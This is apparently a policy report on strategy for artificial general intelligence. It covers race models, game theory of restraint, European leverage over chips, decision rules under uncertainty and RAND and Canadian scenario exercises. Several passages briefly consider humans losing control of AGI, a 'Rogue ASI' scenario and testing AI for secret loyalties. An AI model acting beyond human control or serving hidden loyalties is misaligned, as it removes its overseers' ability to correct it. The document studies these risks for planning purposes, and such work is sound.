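The faster a lead compounds, the less time the other country would have. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report from February 2026, models a loop in which better AI earns its owner more money, which the owner reinvests in even better AI. A strong enough loop makes an early lead permanent, but if the loop is weak, the country that is behind has time to catch up through ordinary research and trade, and theft or sabotage would be a needless risk.

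Once both countries have AGI, it is too late to prevent it, but they can still compete for customers and allies. CNAS wants the United States to offer systems compatible with democracy without unnecessarily restricting other countries' choices. The two countries also have to keep accidents from turning into a war.

Governments may not know which phase they are in. A company could use AGI internally for months before a rival state found out, and the company's government and the rival might disagree about whether it was AGI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that this long period of ambiguity is the main source of danger because it could lead states to miscalculate, and that faster development could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns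 in the same collection that rapid development already leads companies to cut corners.

Better measurement would reduce the ambiguity without speeding up development. CNAS recommends that the United States track the inputs to AGI, such as computing power, and set performance thresholds for the most advanced systems.

### When would two countries hold back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, uses game theory to work out when rivals would choose restraint. In its basic model, two countries each choose a careful pace or an accelerated one that neglects the risks. One of them will develop AGI and get a benefit *A*, while the other gets a smaller benefit *B*. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss *c*, which represents the greater risk of catastrophe. A careful country has a chance *x*, below one half,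 of beating an accelerating rival. If both choose the same pace, their chances are equal.

A country with a careful rival gains by accelerating if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

As an invented example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 20 and *x* be 0.3, which makes the left side 16. If *c* is 10, each country expects 60 if both are careful and 50 if both accelerate, but a country that accelerates while its rival is careful expects 66. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and end up worse off than if both had been careful.

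If *c* rises to 30, a country facing a careful rival gets 60 by being careful too and 46 by accelerating, so restraint can last. But if the rival accelerates, a careful country expects 14, compared with 30 if it also accelerates. In this example, being careful is the better choice only if a country thinks its rival is less than about 47% likely to accelerate. A way to verify the rival's pace can therefore determine whether the countries show restraint or race.

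The structure of the field affects the formula through *A* and *B*. If followers can catch up easily, a country loses little by coming second. Raising *B* from 20 to 80 lowers the left side of the formula from 16 to 4, so even a cost of 10 is enough to make restraint stable. Sullivan and Feldman also think an agreement between the United States and China might be more achievable in World 3, though they attribute this to both countries' awareness of the danger.

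A larger number of rivals has the opposite effect, because each country has more reason to expect that somebody will cheat. If each rival has an independent 10% chance of accelerating, the chance that at least one does is 41% with five rivals and 65% with ten. The payoffs would also change with more players, so the 47% threshold would no longer be exact.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance of AGI in each. If one country cheats, the other can then punish it by accelerating in every later round. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is still far off and careful development brings both countries better returns in the meantime than an all-out race. As AGI gets closer, a country that cheats has fewer future rounds to lose, so both would do best to agree early, although the danger is harder to see then.

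Another RAND model gives less reason for hope. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. The incentives get worse when he adds decisive new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

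Repetition can help restraint in one model but harms it in the other, so its effect depends on the models' assumptions. Both models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that a government can set the pace for its companies and that both governments see the same risks. Neither assumption is true today, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would do little if their companies ignored it.

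### What can countries without a leading developer do?

Most governments have no frontier developer to merge, regulate or slow down. In *The AI Divide*, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) expect the United States and China to control the future of AI and warn that most other countries could be left behind. The British politician Tom Tugendhat, in *The New Bipolar World of AI*, defines AI sovereignty as the ability to design, train, run and protect highly capable systems, a standard that hardly any country meets.

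Europe is in a better position than most, but far behind the leaders. At the end of 2025, Negele and colleagues estimated that Europe's best models were six to 12 months behind the frontier and that it had about 5% of the world's AI computing power, compared with about 75% for the United States and 14% for China. The computing figures are rough because they come from a dataset that covers only 10 to 20% of AI supercomputers. The European Union plans up to five large computing centres with about 500,000 advanced chips in total. OpenAI alone expected to have more than a million by the end of 2025.

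How much this lag matters depends on the structure. If AI reaches a plateau and many companies sell similar models, European businesses can buy what they need, and slow adoption will hurt them more than the lack of a local developer. Powerful open-weight models would let European governments run AI on their own computers, so they would need chips more than a frontier developer of their own. But if one American company has a long lead and keeps its best systems internal, Europe would have to negotiate for access. Automated research could also turn a lag of six months into a much larger gap in capability.

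Europe has two main sources of leverage. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed for nearly all the most advanced chips. Under American pressure, the Dutch government stopped their export to China, which slowed Chinese chipmaking considerably. In theory, Europe could also threaten to delay machines or repairs for chipmakers that supply American companies.

Such a threat would be risky. ASML depends on American technology and staff, and Europe relies on the United States for military protection, cloud computing and energy. China could retaliate against further controls and work harder to build its own machines. ASML's monopoly is therefore more useful for deterring pressure than for forcing a rival to hand over its best models.

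The second source of leverage is the EU's market of about 440 million people. Companies that spend enormous sums on training need foreign customers, so Europe could ask for guaranteed access to advanced models in return for access to its market. Companies may also follow European rules worldwide to avoid making separate versions of their products. Most leading American developers have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. This leverage is stronger when several developers compete for customers than when one developer has no rivals.

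Even allies can lose access to American chips and models. The Biden administration adopted a rule, since revoked, that would have limited chip exports to most EU member states. In June 2026, the American export order on Anthropic's newest models cut off European customers overnight. Negele and colleagues suggest dividing uses of AI by how much control Europe needs over them. Military and intelligence systems probably have to be fully European. Less sensitive services could rely on foreign suppliers, as long as Europe has credible assurances that those services will keep working.

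If Europe wants a frontier developer of its own, it could support national companies, share a project with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, or join an American-led effort. A shared project would give its members more independence but would cost a lot and take years. Joining the Americans would be quicker but leave Europe exposed to decisions made in Washington. The EU also needs unanimous agreement for some of the necessary budget and tax measures, so a single member state could block them.

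A much cheaper step is to hire more people who understand the technology. The EU's AI Office started with a budget of €46 million, less than half of what Britain first gave its AI Security Institute, although the EU is far larger and its office has to enforce the law. Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order a plan for AGI within six months. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That report changed the debate, but a year later the EU had fully carried out only 43 of its 383 recommendations.

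Smaller and poorer countries have neither a company like ASML nor a huge market. They could negotiate jointly with suppliers, use open-weight models where they are good enough, and avoid contracts that tie essential services to one company. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, warns that countries may decline if they adopt AI too slowly and that people may lose control over decisions if they adopt it too much. A country that buys its AI from abroad can still choose which decisions to leave to people.

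### Policies that hold up in most worlds

Several policies are useful regardless of how many leading developers there are or who controls them. Each has drawbacks, and some are less useful in certain scenarios.

- Build government teams that can test advanced models and track chips, computing power and the spread of new abilities. Every other choice depends on knowing how large the lead is and how fast followers are catching up. Countries without a developer need this knowledge too, both to negotiate and to avoid wasting money.
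- Protect model weights and research secrets. This matters for a single national project and for competing companies alike, and it keeps dangerous systems away from criminals. It loses much of its value if developers publish equally capable models.
- Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and disease. They work whichever developer or country built the attacker's AI, and they would be worth having if progress stopped tomorrow. Defenders should get early access to restricted models, because the time before others catch up is short.
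- Keep channels open between rival governments, and develop ways to check what each side is doing. Warnings help prevent a war over an accident in every phase, and agreements to hold back need verification even when both sides want them. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that people can benefit from AI only if rivals keep enough stability between them and humans retain meaningful control. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai sees their argument as a limited but meaningful basis for cooperation between the United States and China.
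- Put outside checks on whoever leads, and test for secret loyalties. A company, a government or a consortium could each misuse a long lead. With many developers the danger of a takeover is smaller, but customers still need to know whom their AI serves.
- Invest in electricity, research and skilled people. Sullivan and Feldman expect these to matter in most of their eight worlds, for adopting AI as well as for developing it. In a close race, however, more computing power can speed up rivals' efforts too, so governments should expand it alongside safety work.
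- Prepare help for people who lose their jobs or income. AI could disrupt work whether one company sells it or anyone can download it, and a government that has lost public support will find every other policy on this list harder to carry out.

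## How can a planner choose without agreed probabilities?

A government that adopted every policy on that list would still have to choose between measures that suit different futures. For example, it could concentrate on strict oversight of the leading developers or on resilience against whatever anyone builds. People who expect different futures will disagree about which is better. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, and only one explicitly requires probabilities.

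### Four rules and one table

Suppose a planner gives each policy *a* a score in each possible world *s*, and call the score *v*(*a*, *s*). The planner could then choose by any of these rules:

- Expected value: choose the policy with the highest probability-weighted total, Σ *p*(*s*) × *v*(*a*, *s*).
- Maximin: find each policy's worst score, the minimum of *v*(*a*, *s*) over all worlds, and choose the policy whose worst score is highest.
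- Minimax regret: work out how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each world, *r*(*a*, *s*) = max *v*(*b*, *s*) − *v*(*a*, *s*), where the maximum is over all policies *b*. Choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest.
- Robust satisficing: set a standard *k*, count the worlds in which *v*(*a*, *s*) ≥ *k*, and choose the policy with the highest count.

The scores in this table are invented, purely to illustrate the rules.

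| Policy | A: one lasting leader | B: several equals | C: widely held open weights | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict oversight of leaders | 90 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Resilience | 30 | 55 | 80 | 30 | 60 |
| A mix of both | 60 | 52 | 55 | 52 | 30 |

Oversight does best in world A, where officials have one company to watch, and worst in world C, where anyone can run the leading models. Maximin selects the mix because its worst score, 52, is higher than any other policy's worst score. Minimax regret also selects the mix, because the mix is never more than 30 points below the best policy in any world, while oversight would fall 70 points short in world C and resilience 60 points short in world A.

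The expected values depend on the probabilities. If A has a probability of 60% and B and C have 20% each, oversight scores 66, the mix 57.4 and resilience 45. If C has 60% and the others 20% each, resilience scores 65, the mix 55.4 and oversight 34. Two officials who agree on every score in the table can still rank the three policies in opposite orders if they assign different probabilities.

The officials may not need exact probabilities to choose a plan. If both give B a 20% chance, oversight is best when A is more than about 49% likely, resilience is best when A is less than about 37% likely, and the mix is best in between. Officials who put A at 55% and 75% can therefore agree on oversight without agreeing on the figure.

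Robust satisficing depends on the standard instead. With a standard of 50, the mix passes in all three worlds and the other policies pass in two. With a standard of 60, each policy passes in one world, so the three tie. With a standard of 61, the mix fails in all three worlds. A planner therefore needs to justify the standard with something outside the table, such as the level of disruption at which hospitals would have to close.

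Very cautious rules can also lead to odd choices. Maximin ranks a policy that scores 53 in every world above one that scores 52 in world B and 100 in the other two. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) similarly criticizes rules that use only the most extreme probability estimates, because they ignore a policy's results under moderate estimates.

### Robust Decision Making

Real decisions involve far more than three worlds. Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed around 2000, uses computer models to test plans in hundreds or thousands of worlds. Analysts start with a plan and look for the worlds in which it fails, rather than predicting the future and then looking for the best plan, as they usually do.

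*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the process as a cycle of four steps. One of its examples is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California.

1. Officials and analysts agree on the goals, the uncertainties and one or more plans to test. The agency had a 2005 plan to use much more groundwater and recycled water, which did not consider climate change.
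2. The analysts run each plan through many possible futures. They tested the 2005 plan in 200, with different assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. The agency counted a future as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of them.
3. The analysts look for what the failures have in common. The main danger was a combination of three conditions: at least 10% less rain and snow, less of it reaching the underground aquifers, and an unexpectedly large effect of climate change on imported water.
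4. Officials compare the plan with alternatives, decide which trade-offs to accept, and return to the first step with a better plan. Keeping the same early actions but checking supply and demand every five years, and responding if the gap grew too large, reduced the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to do more recycling and storage early on, which reduced them to 25. Further improvements would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

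Analysts can also search beyond the futures they tested for cases that would overturn their advice. Mogensen and Thorstad describe a study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies in which analysts used 1,611 futures to represent a much larger set, then searched the full set for counterexamples.

The same steps work for the proposal to delay the leading company's next model by six months. In the earlier model of the company's lead, a rival catches up after *m* months of its own work or *c* months of copying, whichever is shorter. If *m* and *c* could each be 3, 9, 15 or 21, there are 16 possible futures, and the company is still ahead after the delay in nine of them. In the other seven, *m* or *c* is 3. So even if a rival would need 21 months to catch up through its own work, the company would lose its lead during the delay if the rival could copy it in three months.

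They could then revise the policy so that the delay ends as soon as a rival comes within two months of matching the model. The company would keep its lead in all 16 futures, but in seven of them it would get only one month for testing. The officials would have to decide whether a month of testing is worth having, and whether they would notice the rival in time.

Sorting futures into successes and failures makes them easier to judge, but it loses detail. Helgeson discusses a simplified example based on Boston's reservoirs, in which a climate is "wet enough" if the reservoirs have at least a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year, and "too dry" otherwise. Scientists then have to estimate the chances of only two conditions, but "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a severe drought. In the AGI example, a rival overtaking the company by a day would count as a failure just as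 overtaking it by five months would.

The method can also show that a disputed estimate rests on one assumption. In 2007, the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without the guarantee, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 factors, including that assumption, and found that the guarantee would save money over a very wide range of assumptions. Congress renewed it. Estimates of what would happen without an AGI policy are vulnerable in the same way, because they depend on what governments would do in a crisis.

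It is hard to show that these methods lead to better decisions. The water agency's 25 failures occurred in simulations, and it will take decades to see how the plan turns out. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that studies of the method have looked at how people use and perceive it today, because nobody can yet observe the long-term results.

### Adaptive pathways

Most of the water agency's improvement came from being ready to change its plan. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for designing plans that can change, and applies it to water management in the Rhine Delta. In this method, an action reaches its tipping point when it no longer meets the plan's objectives. The date this happens, called the action's "sell-by date", depends on the scenario. A flood barrier might last 40 years if the sea rises quickly and 60 if it rises slowly.

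The planner draws the possible sequences of actions as a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations mark where the planner can switch actions. In one example, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the planner has four alternatives. Two of them work for the rest of the century in every scenario, a third does so in all but one scenario, and the fourth lasts only about five years. A planner can reasonably start with a short-lived action if it is cheap and leaves a good alternative available afterwards.

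Restricting access to an AI model, too, works only until an equally capable open-weight model appears. If that takes four months, the low end of AISI's estimate for hacking, hospitals that need ten months to replace vulnerable systems have to start six months before the restricted model exists.

The earlier table can be used to estimate the value of flexibility. Suppose a government starts with the mix and switches to the best policy once it recognises which world it is in, and that switching recovers half of the points it would otherwise have lost. It then scores 75 in world A, 53.5 in B and 67.5 in C. Its expected score is 69.2 if A is 60% likely and 66.2 if C is 60% likely. In both cases, this is higher than the expected score of the best fixed policy. But if the government reacts late and recovers only a quarter of the points, its expected score when A is 60% likely falls to 63.3, and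 it would have done better to choose oversight from the start.

Haasnoot and colleagues combine the maps with an older approach called adaptive policymaking, which strengthens a plan before anything goes wrong. Planners reduce the harm a plan will probably cause and hedge against harm it might cause. They also prepare to seize likely opportunities and try to shape events in the plan's favour. For a government that relies on overseeing a few leading developers, protecting model weights is a way to shape events, because theft could create more developers to oversee. Faster software repair is a hedge in case the weights leak anyway.

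The planners then choose signposts, which are facts to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which they will act. Depending on the trigger, they might defend the existing plan, correct part of it, take advantage of good news or reconsider the whole plan.

These methods come from climate adaptation, where the problems are slower and simpler. Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, reviewed 238 papers and found that adaptive pathways were moving from theory into practice, but were harder to use when many actors with different values were involved. With AGI, some of those actors are rivals. One government's preparations may lead another to speed up its AI programme, whereas building a dike does not make the sea rise faster. Some choices, such as publishing a model's weights, also leave no way to switch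 to another pathway afterwards.

### How far have these methods reached AI?

Writers on AI governance have adopted the ideas more than the calculations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) treats AI regulation as a problem of deep uncertainty. Its three proposed principles are that policymakers should be able to act early and expand their action if necessary, that rules should respond quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds should suit complex systems.

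The online article series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty* introduces AI governance researchers to simulation models and robust policies, and its second article discusses applying them to the field. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the literature on Robust Decision Making. But nobody appears to have published a study that tests competing policies in hundreds of possible AGI structures.

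One obstacle is the lack of a good model. A water agency has decades of rainfall records and knows how its pipes and reservoirs work. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how AI developers copy, poach staff from and sabotage one another. Robust Decision Making can work with an imperfect model, because analysts use the model to see what follows from different assumptions, not to make predictions. But if the model leaves out theft, analysts will never find a future in which a plan fails because of it.

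### When should a plan change?

Sarma and colleagues give detailed advice on adjusting AI policy as evidence comes in. They focus on when AGI will arrive, but much of their advice also applies to who will control it and how it will be deployed. They separate policies that are valuable on any timeline, such as building the expertise to evaluate AI systems, from those that make sense only on some. The second group includes imposing strict safety requirements soon, which makes sense if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense if it is not.

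They recommend different evidence for different kinds of policy:

- Security measures should respond when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, before anyone sells it. Planners should assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- Support for research, skills and infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and starting is expensive.
- Help for workers can respond to measured changes in jobs, wages and productivity. But governments need years to pass laws and set up retraining programmes, so they have to build the machinery in advance.

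A common argument for acting early is that unnecessary preparation does little harm, while being unprepared could be disastrous. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can use this argument to justify almost any precaution. Premature rules can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage open-source development, which would concentrate power in a few laboratories. A policy designed for a world with few leading laboratories could therefore make that outcome more likely.

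Sarma and colleagues also suggest concrete triggers for reconsidering plans that assume AGI is far away. One is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. Another is AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. People could easily disagree about whether AI has reached the research trigger, even though it sounds precise. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, but writing code is only part of research, and Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that humans still directed research strategy at the leading laboratories.

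Sarma and colleagues caution against treating such thresholds as automatic triggers for a response. AI systems have already passed professional exams, got top marks on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and gained users rapidly. None of these milestones changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore see indicators as a way to organise regular assessment without committing governments to particular responses.

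This history is weaker evidence against triggers than it may seem, because no government had promised to act when a model passed a bar exam. The water agency's plan, by contrast, included a fixed threshold and a duty to respond. Governments could take a middle course in which a trigger obliges a named body to hold a review by a certain date. The law would set a default in case the body fails to decide, such as letting a temporary restriction lapse or a planned one take effect.

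Even a good trigger is useless if the response takes too long. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready by then. They advise governments to start immediately and prioritize actions they can carry out quickly.

### Indicators of structure

The RAND indicators cover reasoning ability, the automation of research, economic effects, spending on computing and performance on tasks that affect national security, but none tracks who has these capabilities. A government that wanted to know which structure was emerging would need other indicators, such as those in this table.

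| Indicator | What a change could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Months between the leader and the next developer | A growing lead points towards world A | The best models may be internal, and errors in test scores may be larger than the gap |
| Number of developers within five points of the top score on Epoch's index | A higher number points towards world B | A different cut-off gives a different count, and several developers may be copying the same leader |
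| Months between the best closed model and an equally good open one | A shorter lag points towards world C | The lag may be short on average but long for the most dangerous abilities |
| Time between a model's first internal use and its release | A longer time may mean that the leader is using its best model to pull ahead | The company may simply be testing more thoroughly or waiting for chips |
| Largest developer's share of computing power | A rising share makes it harder for others to catch up | A rival with better methods may need fewer chips |
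| Government orders that start, stop or redirect a training run | More orders suggest that control is moving to the state | Informal pressure leaves no public record |
| Share of work that agents from different developers pass to one another | A rising share suggests AGI may arrive as a network | Agents with different names may run on the same model |

The lead in months is the most useful single measure because so many policies depend on it, but it is easy to misread. A revision of Epoch's scores has already reversed the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, and a similar revision might activate a trigger set at two months.

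Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but takes time. Suppose the true lead is four months, the trigger is six months, and measurement errors push the measured lead above six months in 16% of quarters. If the trigger requires two such quarters in a row and the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm in any two consecutive quarters falls to about 3%. But if the lead has grown, the government learns this three months later. A developer whose research runs at four times the old pace would make a year's progress in those three months.

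Developers who know what the figures trigger also have reasons to influence them. A leader could hold back a release to seem closer to its rivals, and a follower could tune its model to the tests to seem closer to the leader. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals and updating them much more often than once a year. Companies are best placed to measure how much of their own research AI has automated, but each may be reluctant to share the figure unless its competitors do too.

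### Do the rules hide probabilities?

Mogensen and Thorstad raise the basic objection that robust satisficing relies on a single set of probabilities for the distant future, which its supporters often say nobody can justify. Counting the futures in which a policy succeeds gives the same result as an expected value calculation that treats every future as equally likely and values success at one and failure at zero.

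The choice of futures therefore affects the answer. In the delay example, the company stayed ahead in nine of 16 futures when *m* and *c* could each be 3, 9, 15 or 21 months. If the analyst had chosen 3, 5, 9 and 15 months, the company would have stayed ahead in only four. Both lists look reasonable, and the count changes even though the facts about AI are the same.

Analysts can test a policy against a range of probability estimates and count how many give it a good enough expected value. But this seems to require deciding how much weight each estimate deserves. Someone who thinks a 20% chance and a 60% chance of world A are equally plausible is in effect giving it a 40% chance, which is the kind of single figure the method was supposed to avoid.

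Mogensen and Thorstad offer a partial reply. If the evidence is too thin to support an exact probability, the most reasonable opinion may be the whole range of estimates, none of which is correct. A planner could then measure how much of the range favours a policy without judging which estimate is true. They are unsure how convincing this is, partly because supporters of these methods often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct figure exists. The reply also does not help someone who counts futures, because exactly one future will happen.

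The objection is decisive against treating "succeeds in nine of 16 futures" as evidence that a policy will probably work. It is weaker if the planner uses the futures to find out why a policy fails. For example, the finding that fast copying defeats the delay did not depend on how many of the 16 futures included fast copying. Analysts can also work out which probabilities would change the decision, such as the 37% and 49% in the table, and leave officials to debate those openly.

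### Does the answer depend on the list of options?

Regret compares each policy with the best one on the list, so adding a policy can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes a huge defence programme that scores 120 in world C and nothing in A or B. The mix's largest regret is now 65, in world C, while resilience's is still 60. A planner using minimax regret therefore switches from the mix to resilience, even though the new programme is rejected because its own largest regret is 90.

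Mogensen and Thorstad compare the problem to an election in which each probability estimate is a voter. If 60% of voters want a combination of carbon taxes and subsidies and 40% want taxes alone, the combination wins. But if the ballot lists two versions of the combination and its supporters split evenly between them, taxes alone win with 40%. Officials can divide any policy into more and more versions, so a rule that allows vote-splitting could produce almost any winner.

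Under approval voting, each voter supports every option that is good enough, so the two versions no longer take votes from each other. Robust satisficing similarly favours the policy that is good enough under the most sets of weights for worlds A, B and C. Resilience has the highest expected value under about 50% of the possible sets, oversight under 37% and the mix under 12%. But if an expected value of at least 50 is good enough, the mix qualifies under every set, resilience under 68% and oversight under 50%.

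This works only if the standard is fixed. RAND's researchers have usually measured success by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario, because decision-makers want to avoid choices that will look foolish later. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard is better, especially for catastrophes. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and no policy could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. The same would be true if humans lost control of AGI and no policy could have prevented that.

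Planners still have to justify the standard they fix, since standards of 50 and 60 gave different results. Whatever rule they use, they also can't choose a policy that nobody has proposed. The original table left out the plan that starts with the mix and adapts, although that plan scores higher than the mix in all three worlds. In Robust Decision Making, participants reduce this problem by proposing new policies each time they find a weakness.

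### Are hedges too weak?

A policy that does fairly well in every world may not be strong enough to succeed in any of them, just as a dike half as high as the flood keeps out hardly any water. In the table, suppose that preventing a seizure of power in world A requires a score of at least 80, and that containing widespread misuse in world C requires at least 70. The mix scores 60 in A and 55 in C, so it fails in both, while either of the stronger policies would have succeeded in one.

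Planners can set a separate standard for each world, which would expose this weakness before they chose the mix. They can also hedge without dividing the budget evenly. A government could pay in full for measures needed in several worlds, such as staff who can test advanced models, and prepare more specialised measures only enough to keep them available, so that the plan can adapt later rather than remain a permanent compromise.

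But sometimes no policy meets the standard in every serious case, and the government cannot afford to prepare for all of them. It then has to decide which world is more likely or which failure would be worse, and that decision depends on the disputed probabilities and values. The order of work can still matter. If strengthening hospitals and power grids takes five years and setting up an oversight body takes one, starting with the hospitals and power grids keeps both options open for longer.

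## What have governments and companies done so far?

Officials have practiced making decisions about AGI more often than they have made real ones. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, participants play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, and the group has to agree on a response to a crisis.

RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 two-hour simulation sessions in about a year, covering nine scenarios. They totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

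### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which participants first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

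Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American developers, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China.

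People who already favoured a hard line on China may have found a first-mover advantage easier to believe in, so this doesn't show that the belief makes people more aggressive. RAND could test whether it does by telling half the groups that rivals will copy AGI within two months and the other half that copying will take two years, while keeping everything else the same.

The exercise is better evidence of what a government would lack in such a crisis. Participants had to judge whether China's schedule and the company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly. They also wanted an agreed way for officials and AI companies to work together.

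Many suggested helping American laboratories with capital, looser energy rules or access to classified data. If the government helped only the company that asked, that company would extend its lead and have closer ties to the state.

*Two Moonshots* starts with a race between two countries, so it can't show what officials would do if dozens of developers had AGI. Another RAND scenario deals with misuse. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

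### Canada's scenario day

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers (many, a few, or one that nobody can catch). *AI National Security Scenarios* describes the five scenarios for 2030 that they chose from the 30 combinations.

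| Scenario | Capability | Who has it | Main response proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Little better than in 2026 | Many companies in many countries | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Just short of AGI | Many companies in many countries | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Controllable superintelligence | Two or more developers | Cooperate internationally to prevent war |
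| Hyperpower | Controllable superintelligence | One developer | Cooperate internationally so that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence | Nobody controls it | Cooperate internationally to prevent its development |

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them. They thought controllable superintelligence very unlikely but included it because some companies are aiming for it. But *Hypercompetition* is mostly about conflict between superpowers. As with the British scenarios, none of these scenarios examines what would happen if many small developers had highly capable AI they could control.

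The background paper also lists strong security among the factors that would leave fewer leading developers, so a government that protects its developers' secrets also helps keep the field concentrated.

Workshop participants particularly emphasised spreading control of advanced systems, but the recommendations also include limiting the spread of systems that could help terrorists. A government could try to do both by dividing control among several accountable organisations without letting everyone download the model, though it would still have to decide how many organisations are enough.

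*AI National Security Scenarios* divides policies into "no regrets" measures, which are useful in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. Governments would normally carry out the first group and only prepare the second. The workshop's organisers recommend starting on both as soon as possible because the stakes are so high and they think acting now would cost relatively little.

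But some of the bets conflict. For *AI Stall*, the list recommends removing regulatory barriers to rapid adoption. For *Precarious Precipice*, it recommends international limits, if needed, on how much of society AI automates. A government could prepare for both but couldn't fully carry out both at once. The summary also gives no cost estimates to support the claim that acting now is cheap.

### Four years of Intelligence Rising

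*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies.

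In each two-year turn, a team can take two policy actions and decide how to use its research capacity. It can keep some of its choices secret. The facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

The games often ended with several powers rather than one, because more than one team reached the most advanced AI on the final turn. This was not necessarily safer, since each team rolled separately to see whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to make the outcome bad. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance that all were safe would be 64% with two systems and 51% with three.

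In the games, American companies usually sided with the US government, and Chinese companies with theirs. China often nationalised its companies, while the United States more often formed partnerships that let companies make the final decision on deployment. Teams stole research secrets or model weights in nearly every game. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team cheated.

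Some of these patterns come from the rules. The designers made companies outpace governments unless the governments acted early. Facilitators made an American team pass extra tests before it could nationalise a company, to represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Facilitators could also announce an independent discovery that gave every team the same breakthrough, which made a close finish more likely.

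The results also depend on who plays. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams playing China tended to give safety a high priority. But most of the games took place in Britain, the United States or online, and none of the listed in-person games was in China. The finding reflects how these players imagine the Chinese government, whose officials may behave very differently.

The results also depend on the memories of three facilitators who helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, though they wrote separate reports for some clients. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits.

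### How did the games compare with events?

In games of *Intelligence Rising*, American companies and the US government often disagreed about autonomous weapons, and in quite a few games the company agreed to build them in return for resources or favourable policy. A similar dispute arose in 2026, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

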